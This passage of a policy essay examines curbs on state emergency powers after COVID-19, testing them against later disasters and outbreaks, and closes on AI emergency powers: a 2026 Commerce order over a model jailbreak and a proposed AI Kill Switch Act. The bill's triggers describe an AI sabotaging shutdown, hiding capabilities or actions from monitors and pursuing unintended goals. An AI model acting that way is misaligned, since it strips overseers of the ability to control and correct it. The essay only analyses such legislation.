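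A later study suggests one way some of the laws might have cost lives. In *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths*, Ruhm (2024) estimated deaths above the number predicted from earlier years, which removes some of the long-standing differences between states. He put the total at 1.18 million over two years. He calculated that it would have been 10% to 21% lower, or roughly 118,000 to 248,000 fewer deaths, if every state had adopted restrictions like those of the ten strictest, and 13% to 17% higher if every state had adopted restrictions like those of the ten most lenient. Changes in people's behaviour were associated with half to four-fifths of the difference.

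Solomon (2024) reports that states that required masks or vaccination had fewer excess deaths and states that prohibited such mandates had more, while limits on activities mostly had no link to excess deaths. So if curtailment raised death rates, bans on mandates are a more likely cause than time limits on declarations. But this study is also observational. A legislature that bans mask mandates probably represents many people who would not have worn masks, and they might have faced a higher risk even without the ban.

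### Evidence that could separate the explanations

No later study appears to have repeated the test of what caused the limits. Doing so would require data on how strict each state's rules were before its legislature voted. An average over the whole pandemic would include months after a limit took effect, when the law may have made the rules milder.

Better legal data would help too. Moran-McCabe and Baumle point out that their dataset has no variables for the length of a time limit or the measures a law bans. On their list, Alaska counts the same as Kentucky, although Alaska's 2021 law mainly let people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine without documenting their reasons. With those details, researchers could check whether legislatures banned the measures their own states had used or copied bans from elsewhere. They would also need to include vetoed bills, because a legislature whose bill was vetoed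 can have reacted as strongly as one whose bill became law.

Votes by individual legislators would be more informative than comparisons between the fifty states. If restrictions in a legislator's own state drove the reaction, Republicans whose districts had long closures should have supported limits more than Republicans elsewhere. If anger spread between states, support should have been higher in lenient states where people watched television news from a strict neighbour. If party strategy drove the reaction, Republicans should have voted much the same way everywhere.

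Laws passed after the restrictions ended could provide another test. A second dataset from the Center for Public Health Law Research covers laws enacted from May 2022 to September 2024. Anger over closures should have faded by then, so if strictness in 2020 still predicted which states passed new limits, that would be evidence of a lasting reaction.

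## What later outbreaks and disasters have shown

A limit on emergency power does direct harm when it stops officials from using a power they want to use. Schwab opens his case with an imagined disaster in Kentucky in which tornadoes strike, a dam breaks, and the governor's 30 days may run out before lawmakers meet. He left the practical effects to later research, and enough real emergencies have occurred since 2021 for a first test. No clear case has emerged of one of the new laws stopping a health measure that officials tried to take in a later outbreak. But the new time limits cut short two measures that governors wanted to continue, one against opioid overdoses in Pennsylvania and one against fuel prices in Kentucky.

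### Kentucky's tornadoes and floods

Tornadoes killed about 80 people in Kentucky on December 10, 2021, less than four months after the state's supreme court let the 30-day limit take effect. The legislature's regular session began in early January. The House voted 88 to 0 on January 10 to extend Governor Beshear's storm orders, and the Senate agreed 24 to 0 on January 13, according to LegiScan's *KY HJR29* (2022). The resolution, which Beshear signed the same day, kept the emergency declaration and orders on price gouging and unemployment benefits in force until April 14.

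Thirty days had passed since the storms by January 13, so the declaration may have formally lapsed for a few days, though any lapse seems to have made no practical difference. The Kentucky General Assembly's *A Joint Resolution extending emergency executive actions related to severe weather* says it is "debatable" whether the limit applied to some of the storm orders at all, and that lawmakers did not intend to delay any federal disaster money.

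The doubt comes from a part of the statute that Schwab's account leaves out. In FindLaw's copy of the statute, an order that restricts schools, businesses, gatherings, worship or local governments, or that imposes quarantine, ends after 30 days unless the legislature approves more time. Any other order can continue if a mayor, a county's chief executive or a local legislative body asks for it in writing, but only in that place and for as long as they ask.

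Most orders after a storm relax rules, so they can continue if local officials request it. When floods struck eastern Kentucky in July 2022, for example, state officials allowed pharmacies to make emergency refills, let electricians with out-of-state licenses volunteer, and waived the fees for replacing lost driver's licenses. Governor Andy Beshear declared the emergency on July 28, and President Biden approved federal disaster aid the next day.

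The floods killed at least 38 people. Beshear told reporters that county leaders were ready to ask for an extension if the legislature did not meet in time. Latek's *Beshear to call special session addressing eastern Ky. flooding* quotes him as saying, "I'm not concerned that we won't be able to extend the orders." The Office of the Governor of Kentucky's *Flood Response* records that he extended the emergency on August 26, a day before the 30 days ended. He also called a special session that month, but the Kentucky Association of Counties lists the session's purposes as recovery money and relief for flooded school districts, such as looser attendance rules.

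The year before, at the September 2021 session on COVID-19, lawmakers had also extended the emergency for a smaller flash flood in Nicholas County by 30 days, according to Marshall County Daily's *Lawmakers approve joint resolution extending COVID-19 emergency orders* (2021). So far, Schwab's tornado scenario has not happened in the state where he set it. The stricter half of the statute, which would govern closures and quarantine in a pandemic, has not had a comparable test.

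### A fuel emergency that ended in most of Kentucky

Local requests worked less well for Beshear in 2026. On May 5 he declared an emergency over fuel prices, driven up by the war in Iran, and cut the state's gas tax by 10 cents a gallon. The attorney general agreed to the cut. Beshear warned local officials that fuel distributors would find a single statewide tax easier to apply than rates that varied from place to place, according to the Kentucky Association of Counties (2026).

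The chief executives of only six of Kentucky's 120 counties asked Governor Andy Beshear to continue a gas tax cut, as did Louisville's mayor and 33 city mayors. In the order that followed, *State of Emergency* (Beshear, 2026), he wrote that he "would have preferred extending the State of Emergency statewide" but would have needed a request from every county. He kept the tax cut until June 30 in the places that had asked, and told people elsewhere to expect gas prices to rise by 10 cents from June 11. He blamed the laws passed after COVID-19, according to radio station Quicksie 98.3's report *Beshear extends gas tax reduction in communities that requested it*.

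This is the clearest known case of one of the new limits stopping a governor from doing what he wanted, but it is a poor example of harm. Beshear expected the cut to save drivers $26.8 million in a month, but the state would lose that revenue, and Republican legislators opposed the cut. The average price had fallen from a peak of $4.98 a gallon in April to $3.74 by June 9. Boucek and colleagues would reserve emergency powers for problems that lawmakers cannot address in time, and a legislature has time to vote on a tax. A supporter of the 2021 law could reasonably say that it worked as intended.

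### Pennsylvania's 21-day limit

Pennsylvania's limit has no local route around it, so only the legislature can extend a declaration. It has done so in time after several disasters:

| Emergency | Declared | First extension | Later extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Ida | August 31, 2021 | September 21, the last possible day | Not needed before October 27 |
| Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge, Pittsburgh | January 28, 2022 | February 9 | To September 30, 2022 |
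| Collapse of Interstate 95, Philadelphia | June 12, 2023 | June 30, three days before the deadline | Two, the second in February 2024 |

Pennsylvania lawmakers voted unanimously to extend Governor Wolf's disaster declaration for Hurricane Ida, but for about a month less than he had requested (Caruso, 2021, *PA General Assembly Votes To Extend Governor’s Hurricane Ida Disaster Declaration*). Ida had killed at least four people in the state, and survivors in six counties needed the declaration to obtain federal money. The Senate majority leader said both chambers would be in session if Wolf needed more time. Katie Muth, a Democratic senator, complained that disaster response was now "at the mercy, unfortunately, of the political process."

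Pennsylvania had less trouble extending its disaster declaration after the Fern Hollow Bridge collapsed in Pittsburgh. LegiScan's *PA HR173* (2022) shows that the legislature approved an extension nine days before the declaration was due to expire, and KDKA-TV's *Disaster Declaration Extended For Fern Hollow Bridge Collapse* reports a second extension so that state agencies could keep helping with repairs.

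The Interstate 95 vote came closer to the deadline. The Senate approved the extension 50 to 0 on June 28 (Pennsylvania Senate Democrats, 2023), but *Neilson rallies successful effort to keep I-95 work on schedule* (Pennsylvania House Democrats, 2023) describes a "last-minute effort" to finish on June 30. By then the state had reopened the highway on temporary lanes. The governor had used his unilateral powers during the days when speed mattered most, and the legislature's votes covered the slower rebuilding. LegiScan's *PA HR279* (2024) records the later extensions.

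Wolf declared the opioid emergency in January 2018 and renewed it 15 times, for 90 days each. In August 2021 he had to ask the legislature to extend it, and the legislature refused. Republican leaders said that legislation and other measures had already achieved many of the declaration's benefits, according to the Associated Press' *Pennsylvania allows opioid emergency declaration to lapse* (2021). They promised to make the overdose crisis a priority that fall.

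Governor Tom Wolf lost powers he was still using when Pennsylvania's opioid disaster declaration ended in August 2021. According to WHYY's *Wolf wants to extend opioid emergency declaration; GOP skeptical*, the declaration had loosened regulations and let agencies share resources, which helped people enter treatment faster. The Philadelphia Inquirer's editorial *Gov. Tom Wolf’s opioid disaster declaration is over* (2021) warned that jails would pay more for naloxone, which reverses overdoses. It also warned that patients would find it harder to start buprenorphine, an addiction treatment, because the state would no longer waive the face-to-face visit with a doctor. First responders could still distribute naloxone because the state had by then written that permission into regulations. The Pennsylvania Medical Society's *PA’s Opioid Disaster Declaration Ended on Aug. 25* (2021) told doctors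 not to expect substantial changes in their daily duties.

Death figures cannot show how much harm the lapse caused. Overdoses killed 5,403 people in Pennsylvania in 2017 and about 4,500 in each of the next two years. Deaths rose above 5,000 in 2020, while the declaration was still in force. The pandemic and changes in the drug supply also affected these totals.

After three and a half years, lawmakers had had plenty of time to debate the useful parts of the declaration and pass them as ordinary law, but they would not necessarily do so. They could end a declaration with one vote, but keeping each thing it allowed might take a separate bill. When they ended the COVID-19 emergency in June 2021, they unintentionally brought back alcohol rules that stopped restaurants from selling cocktails to go. A bill to allow the sales permanently had support from both parties and passed the House, but it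 died in the Senate.

### Measles in Texas, South Carolina and Utah

Officials respond to measles outbreaks mostly with powers they hold without an emergency declaration. People can develop measles up to 21 days after exposure and spread it before the rash appears, so health departments try to keep unvaccinated contacts at home for those three weeks. In early 2026, 92% of measles patients nationwide were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, according to the American Hospital Association's *Measles cases reach 583 in Utah outbreak* (2026).

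The 2025 Texas measles outbreak reached 762 cases and killed two children. Schools had to exclude pupils with known or suspected measles until four days after the rash appeared. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *Measles Overview for School Nurses* says only that unvaccinated people who had been exposed "should be advised" to stay home. The CDC reports that health officials recommended a 21-day exclusion for exposed pupils without evidence of immunity.

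If Texas's health commissioner had declared a public health emergency, schools could have excluded unvaccinated pupils before any known exposure. A department spokesperson said in February 2025 that the state had no plans to declare one because more than 90% of Texans were vaccinated against measles, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas leaders quiet amid the biggest measles outbreak in decades* (2025). The state also did not enforce or track home quarantine.

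The statewide average was a weak reason for restraint because vaccination among kindergartners was as low as 77.3% in one county in the outbreak area. Excluding more pupils would still have missed many of the children at risk, since the school policy did not cover home-schooled children or those at unaccredited private schools. The commissioner had the power to exclude pupils and chose not to use it, so the Texas response is evidence about officials' judgment, not about the effects of curtailing emergency powers. Money was a separate problem, as the federal government cancelled about $11 billion in leftover pandemic health grants in March 2025 and Dallas County called off dozens of vaccination clinics.

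South Carolina's measles outbreak passed the Texas total in January 2026 (Washington Examiner, *South Carolina measles outbreak surpasses Texas disease surge with nearly 800 cases*, 2026). It ended in April after 997 cases, 932 of them in unvaccinated people (The Washington Times, 2026). Moran-McCabe and Baumle list the state among those with new limits, yet its health department used quarantine extensively, with 557 people in quarantine and 20 in isolation on January 27 (South Carolina Department of Public Health, 2026).

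Over six months the department sent nearly 2,300 quarantine letters, and 874 pupils stayed out of school, according to PBS's *South Carolina's measles outbreak is over after sickening nearly 1,000 people* (2026). Measles vaccinations in Spartanburg County, where most cases occurred, rose 94% from the year before. CIDRAP's *South Carolina measles outbreak ends as US cases near 1,800* (2026) puts the cost to the state at $2.1 million, or about $2,100 a case. It also reports that the pupils were "asked" to quarantine, so the quarantine numbers may reflect families' cooperation as much as the department's power to compel them.

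Utah is a more likely place to find a blocked response, because its 2021 law restricts state and local health officials in more ways than any other state's. Utah's measles outbreak passed 600 cases in April 2026 (American Hospital Association, *Utah measles outbreak rises to 602 cases*, 2026) and reached 687 by mid-June (KSL, *Utah's measles outbreak is a year old*, 2026). That spring the Juab School District said it could not keep pupils out of school if they insisted on attending (KSL, *Juab School District reports confirmed measles case as statewide outbreak grows*, 2026).

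Of the statements from the three outbreaks, this one comes closest to describing a missing power, but it does not establish that the 2021 law took the power away. A school district is not a health department and may never have had the authority to exclude healthy pupils on its own. The question would be settled only if health officials tried to order an exclusion and were refused on legal grounds.

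### Mpox in 2022

Mpox, a viral disease that spreads mainly through close physical contact, reached the United States in May 2022 and infected more than 30,000 people there within about a year. Officials needed vaccine above all, and the federal government controlled the supply. It declared a public health emergency on August 4. Five days later the Food and Drug Administration allowed clinics to inject a fifth of the usual dose into the skin, so the limited supply could vaccinate many more people.

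The governors of New York, Illinois and California had declared their own emergencies a few days earlier. New York's legislature had withdrawn the governor's broad power to issue directives in 2021, under Kathy Hochul's predecessor, but Hochul could still suspend statutes. She used that older power to let more health workers, including pharmacists and midwives, give the vaccine, and hardly anyone objected.

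No governor ordered businesses to close over mpox. Health departments relied on vaccination and on advice to gay and bisexual men, who accounted for most of the cases. A vaccine shortage delayed the response in the early weeks, and broader emergency powers for governors could not have relieved it.

### Bird flu on dairy farms

Federal scientists confirmed H5N1 bird flu in dairy herds in March 2024. By the end of 2025 it had reached more than 1,000 herds and infected about 70 people, most of them farm workers. Officials ran into a long-standing legal obstacle, because the CDC cannot normally enter a private farm to test people or animals unless the state invites it and the owner agrees. Investigators who described the first human case from a Texas dairy could not study the farm where the patient worked.

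Agriculture officials had stronger powers than health officials because the 2021 backlash left animal-health statutes largely unchanged. In April 2024, the US Department of Agriculture began requiring a negative test before lactating dairy cows could cross state lines. Colorado made weekly milk testing compulsory at its dairies in July, and the department ordered milk testing nationwide in December. Health officials therefore depended on agencies concerned mainly with the herd and the industry, and on workers who might avoid testing for fear of losing wages or drawing the attention of immigration officers.

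Federal policy mattered too. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled funding for the drug company Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine. Repealing every state limit on emergency powers passed since 2020 would not have changed that decision or given the CDC access to more farms.

### Why the limits may still do harm

Officials in these outbreaks did not need to close businesses or require masks across a state, the measures that legislatures had banned or restricted most. Measles has an effective vaccine that most people have already received, and mpox and H5N1 did not spread easily through offices and shops. A new respiratory virus with no vaccine would be different, but none has emerged since legislatures limited health powers.

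The quick extensions in Kentucky and Pennsylvania are also a poor guide to how legislatures would act in a pandemic. Those votes were unanimous because storm damage and collapsed roads divide almost nobody, and a declaration brings in federal money without restricting people much. When the parties disagreed, over opioids and fuel, lawmakers refused one extension and granted part of the other. This record weakens the claim that a part-time legislature cannot act within 30 days, but a divided legislature may still choose not to.

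Some harm would leave no public trace. An official who knows that an order is illegal will probably never draft it, and one who expects the legislature to retaliate may hold back even when the order is legal. To outsiders, both would seem to have thought the measure unnecessary. Threats, staff losses and tight budgets can also keep officials from issuing orders. To find the orders that health officers considered and dropped, researchers would have to interview the officers and read the legal advice they received.

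Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which had both curtailed emergency powers, had measles outbreaks in late 2026. Pennsylvania had confirmed 1,004 cases that year by October 5, according to the American Hospital Association, and has since recorded its seventh measles-associated death. In Wisconsin, a second child had died by November 13, the association reports. Neither state's curtailment removed the power to quarantine people suspected of being infected, so the curtailments would not explain a slow response unless officials had wanted a broader order, such as one covering people with no known exposure.

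## Emergency laws designed to keep legislative support

In *Resecuring Public Health Powers*, a presentation on a draft model statute, the law professor Robert Gatter argues that people frustrated with emergency orders end up attacking the laws behind them. He wants those laws to include a "safety valve" for contesting a declaration or order, which might give legislatures less reason to repeal the laws or cut the powers they grant.

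### When the legislature does nothing

The effect of these laws depends heavily on what happens if lawmakers never vote. In Kentucky, restrictions such as business closures lapse after 30 days without a vote, and the governor cannot simply declare the same emergency again.

Arkansas has the opposite default for statewide public health emergencies. Under the Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 403 of the Regular Session* (2021), a governor who wants to renew a 60-day declaration must send a written reason to the Legislative Council, a committee of senators and representatives, at least ten days before the declaration expires. The renewal takes effect unless a majority of the members present vote against it.

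Pennsylvania's rule before 2021 let the governor renew an emergency alone and veto any measure to end it.

Suppose a new respiratory virus causes a 60-day outbreak. The governor declares an emergency on the first day and closes bars. The House supports the closure, while the Senate wants it to end immediately.

| Rule | Day 30 | Day 60 | If both chambers were opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses (Kentucky) | The closure ends, because the Senate will not extend it | The governor still needs both chambers to restart it | The closure ends by day 30 at the latest |
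| Continues unless vetoed (Arkansas) | The declaration continues, because the House will not vote to end it | The governor can renew unless the council objects | They can end the emergency, overriding a veto by simple majority |
| Continues until a bill ends it (Pennsylvania before 2021) | The closure continues | The governor can renew alone | They need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto |

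The Senate prevails halfway through the outbreak in Kentucky but never in Pennsylvania. In Arkansas, the result depends partly on who closed the bars. If the governor ordered the closure during the first 60 days, it lasts as long as the declaration. If the state Board of Health ordered it, a subcommittee of the council would have to meet within four business days and could cancel the closure immediately.

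A single hostile chamber seldom causes a backlash because it cannot repeal an emergency statute alone. The risk is greater when both chambers oppose the governor but cannot end an emergency. This happened in Pennsylvania in 2020, and lawmakers responded with a constitutional amendment. Arkansas's rule avoids this problem while still letting an emergency response continue when the chambers disagree. Kentucky's rule also gives lawmakers less reason to repeal the statute, but mainly because it already gives them most of what they would gain from repeal.

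Arkansas's council first used its power on March 29, 2021, when Governor Asa Hutchinson asked for another 60 days of the COVID-19 emergency. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Governor gets health emergency extension* reports that some members thought the emergency had gone on too long. According to UALR Public Radio, the council debated at length, rejected by voice vote a motion to deny the extension, and then approved five related executive orders.

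Hutchinson let that emergency expire in May and declared another on July 29. Act 403 required both chambers to meet within eight business days to consider ending it. No representative filed a resolution to do so, and a senator withdrew the only one filed in the Senate, according to the Arkansas House (2021). Hutchinson told reporters that "now we all have one voice", as UALR Public Radio (2021) reported. Lawmakers had not objected to the declaration, but that same week they declined his request to let school districts require masks, one of the main measures it might have supported. They had banned such requirements that spring.

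### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter version of the rule that emergencies lapse. His plan, written with terrorist attacks in mind, would let the president act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of Congress could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two-month renewal would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60% for any later one.

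In a chamber of 100 members, 41 opponents could end an emergency after about two months, 31 after four months and 21 after six. An executive who wanted to extend the emergency would have to win over more of the opposing party at each stage. Measures that survived would have support from both parties, so a new majority would have less reason to repeal the law that allowed them.

But the required majority rises over time, whether or not the danger is falling. Under this plan, a fifth of either chamber could have ended the COVID-19 emergency nine months into the pandemic, when deaths in the United States were approaching their peak. Ackerman's supporters can reply that a simple majority could still pass ordinary laws to keep the most important measures. That works better for Congress than for a part-time state legislature. In the 60-day outbreak, the hostile Senate would end the emergency within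 two weeks, sooner than in Kentucky.

Kansas once had a comparable rule. An opinion article in National Review (2021) praised it for allowing one 30-day extension after the first 15 days and then requiring a unanimous vote of the State Finance Council, made up of the governor and legislative leaders. Kansas lawmakers were not satisfied with the rule and rewrote the emergency statute that spring.

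### The Uniform Law Commission's model act

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for states to copy, approved the Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act in Honolulu in July 2023, according to its *ULC 2023 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2023). In the draft that Gatter presented, a declaration lasts 90 days and the governor can renew it any number of times. A renewal is valid only if the legislature has a chance to be in session during at least the first five days of the renewal period, but lawmakers do not have to approve it. They would have no formal role in a 60-day outbreak.

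Several clauses in the draft respond to 2020 rulings in Michigan and Wisconsin against broadly worded powers. The draft keeps a general power to reduce the harm from an emergency and adds 20 specific purposes for which a governor may issue orders. The governor must consider six factors before issuing an order and publish the record behind it. Orders are exempt from the rulemaking requirements that led a court to strike down Wisconsin's stay-at-home order, but anyone with standing can challenge them in court. Gatter explains that the drafters left out a legislative veto because of the Pennsylvania ruling in *Wolf v. Scarnati*.

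Diller thinks these procedural requirements are so weak that any politically competent governor could evade them. He considers the act a step backwards for states that have already limited their governors, but probably an improvement for states whose governors still have broad powers and few checks. His objection is strongest on renewal, because a legislature that can meet but cannot end an emergency may become more frustrated, as Pennsylvania's did.

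Schwab finds the act impractical for governors. Once a declaration expires, for whatever reason, the governor must wait at least 15 days before issuing a similar one. That could matter if a virus seemed to disappear but returned within a week, although a cautious governor could avoid the gap by renewing the declaration before it expired. Schwab also objects that the act requires a declaration to be "rationally based on evidence" without defining how much evidence is enough, which gives judges room to follow their own politics. He and Diller want very different laws, but both object to how little the act involves the legislature.

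No state has adopted the act, so its safety valve remains untested. Schwab's 2026 article reports that the commission's tracking page showed no bill to adopt it in any state, and that conservative caucuses in 11 states had pledged to oppose it.

### Reasons, sessions and referendums

In 2023, Mello and Gostin proposed giving officials clearer authority to issue orders that affect whole groups of people. In return, the law would set stronger standards for those orders, provide for public and legislative input, and give lawmakers meaningful checks.

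Mello and Gostin, quoted by Schwab, suggest consulting legislative or public advisory bodies after "three to four months", when first reactions have settled and officials have some evidence of what is working. That may be too late to prevent a backlash, since Kansas passed its first limits in June 2020, about three months after its emergency began.

Schwab's automatic legislative session would come sooner, after 30 or 60 days. Minnesota already has a similar rule. The Washington Policy Center's *Senate holds emergency powers work session* explains that the state's governor must call a special session if a peacetime emergency lasts longer than 30 days. Governor Tim Walz called lawmakers back repeatedly in 2020. The Republican Senate voted to end the emergency, but the Democratic House did not, so the emergency continued. The Senate also used two of the sessions to remove Walz's labor and commerce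 commissioners, which it could do without the House.

Moran-McCabe and Baumle do not list Minnesota among the states with new limits. The sessions may have helped prevent them by giving opponents a regular debate and vote. But a divided legislature was unlikely to pass new limits anyway, and the removals suggest that the sessions did not end the hostility.

Schwab also wants governors to report more to lawmakers during an emergency. Colorado requires three public meetings a year between the governor's office and legislative committees while a disaster emergency lasts. Connecticut went further during the pandemic, when a bipartisan committee reviewed declarations and the legislature gradually turned some of the governor's orders into ordinary law. Passing laws addresses the complaint about rule by one person more directly than reporting does, because lawmakers decide which policies to keep.

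For a very long emergency, Schwab proposes a binding statewide vote after about six months on either the emergency or its most restrictive measures. By then people would know how much the restrictions burdened them. Gerrymandered districts would not affect the result, and voters could reject a business closure without weakening the next governor. Pennsylvania's 2021 ballot, by contrast, offered only permanent changes to the constitution.

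Schwab's referendum would be difficult to hold in time to matter. A state would have to print ballots and allow a campaign while the outbreak changed, and the measure might be unnecessary, or newly urgent, by election day. The referendum could also have the low turnout he criticizes in the Pennsylvania vote, unless it coincided with a general election.

### Renewal votes in Britain, Germany and Congress

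Britain's Parliament passed the *Coronavirus Act 2020* in three sitting days, with a two-year sunset clause and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. If members rejected a motion that the temporary provisions "should not yet expire", ministers had to end them within 21 days. De Londras (2021), in *Six-Monthly Votes on the Coronavirus Act 2020*, notes that the bill received very little scrutiny as it passed and that the government promised later review.

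The Commons voted to keep the Coronavirus Act's temporary provisions by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, according to the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Act renewal*. The Conversation's *Coronavirus emergency powers* reports that members had 90 minutes for the first review and 210 for the second, and had to keep or reject all the provisions together. The Conservative MP David Davis had warned in March 2020 that the vote could become "a rubber stamp", in a speech quoted by CVRO (2021), a research group that tracked the reviews. The Bingham Centre, which studies the rule of law, concluded that members' only practical option was to vote for renewal, because rejecting the whole act would have had such serious consequences.

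The six-monthly vote also did not cover the most disputed measures, England's lockdown rules, because ministers made them under a 1984 public health law. William Wragg, who chaired the Commons committee that examined the act, complained that Parliament never had the substantive debate it had been promised, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*. His committee also warned that a sunset clause can help stronger and broader powers get through Parliament, the Institute of Licensing reports. If so, promising a later review may lead to heavier use of emergency powers and more resentment of them.

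Germany's national parliament, the Bundestag, declared an epidemic emergency in March 2020. A law passed a year later made the declaration lapse unless members renewed it every three months. They renewed it twice that summer, then let it expire in November 2021, although infections were at a record high. The parties forming the new government replaced it with a shorter list of permitted measures, which they expanded in December. Officials kept some powers after the lapse because parliament was sitting and these parties had the majority to pass a substitute. An American governor facing a hostile legislature could not count on lawmakers to pass one.

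In the United States, the Patriot Act of 2001 gave several new surveillance powers an expiry date. Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the others, including section 215, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The renewals were fairly routine until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the bulk collection in 2013. When section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, Congress renewed it but ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the power lapse. The anger was over the bulk collection, but the sunset clause set a deadline by which supporters of the power needed opponents' votes to renew it. A clause that makes officials more accountable can therefore also make their powers easier to curtail.

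### Whether such clauses prevent a backlash

No study appears to have tested whether a renewal or review clause makes a legislature less likely to cut emergency powers later. Results in the states that already required legislative approval before 2020 are discouraging. Kansas, South Carolina and Utah all passed new limits by May 2022. Michigan's governor lost the powers granted by the 1945 act, and Wisconsin's courts restricted both the governor and the health department.

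These states are not a fair test, because officials in several of them got around the approval rule. Michigan's governor and Wisconsin's health secretary relied on other statutes, and South Carolina's governor kept declaring new emergencies. Lawmakers who believed they had a check and then saw an official avoid it may have been angrier than lawmakers who never had one. A ban on repeated declarations, such as Kentucky's, would prevent South Carolina's workaround but not the use of other statutes.

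Parliament's six-monthly votes probably do not explain why Britain kept its 1984 public health law after the pandemic. A British government normally controls the Commons, so the executive did not face a hostile majority trying to restrain it.

Kentucky offers some support for letting lawmakers judge orders one at a time. In September 2021, they extended pandemic orders that included measures making prescription refills easier and recognizing doctors and nurses licensed in other states. *General Assembly Extends State Of Emergency* (James, 2021) quotes the Republican House speaker, David Osborne, as saying that most people agreed with most of the orders. Governor Beshear said that 95% of his team's basic work survived. But lawmakers had already cut his powers by then, so their willingness to keep these orders does not show whether giving them a say in 2020 would have prevented the cuts.

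## Whether to use AI emergency powers sparingly

Congress has never passed an emergency law for artificial intelligence. When the US government ordered restrictions on two new AI models in June 2026, it relied on an export law. That order is the closest thing so far to an AI emergency order. Lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed emergency powers specifically for AI.

### The order of June 12, 2026

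The Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, barring any foreign national from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The ban covered foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

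The government gave no public reason at the time. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said the concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

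Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. It often uses these letters to stop sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the power covers a chatbot. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

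Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers learned in training. The Commerce Department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. However, the rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

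### How Congress, companies and the courts reacted

Six days after the order, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Commerce a list of questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the export statute requires for new controls on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that such letters from the department did not need the review that license applications receive, according to S&P Global (2026).

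Kessler also said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the president's executive order of that June. The order invites developers to let the government test new models up to 30 days before release. It calls the testing voluntary, and an article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory system that had no statute behind it. But a company that has watched Commerce shut down a rival's products may not feel free to refuse. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI said this restriction should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

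The liberal Center for American Progress (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*) and the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation (*What Should Be Done*, 2026) both concluded that the government had in effect begun licensing AI models. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not published its testing framework in October.

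Much of the criticism concerned procedure. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. Five Democratic senators made a similar case in a letter that August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that the security concerns may have been real and wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about the dangers, but warned that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models.

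No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that relied on the models, sued on June 23 and claimed "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

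Anthropic won a separate case in August, when a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had violated its constitutional rights by labelling it a supply-chain risk (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). The company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. EFF, a digital-rights group, saw the export controls as an extension of that dispute, while Kessler said they were based on an evaluation of the models' risks. If EFF is right, the June order is better evidence about political retaliation than about how governments handle AI emergencies.

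### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Their operators would have to keep the technical ability to switch them off.

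The secretary could issue an order after any of these incidents:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

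Only incidents involving unintended conduct must meet a minimum level of harm, so a system that hides something trivial from a monitor would qualify. The main safeguard is that the order must be "proportionate". A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

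The bill puts no time limit on an order. The secretary must report to Congress, but Congress gets no vote on whether the order continues. The bill therefore lacks the renewal rules that might keep lawmakers from turning against the power later.

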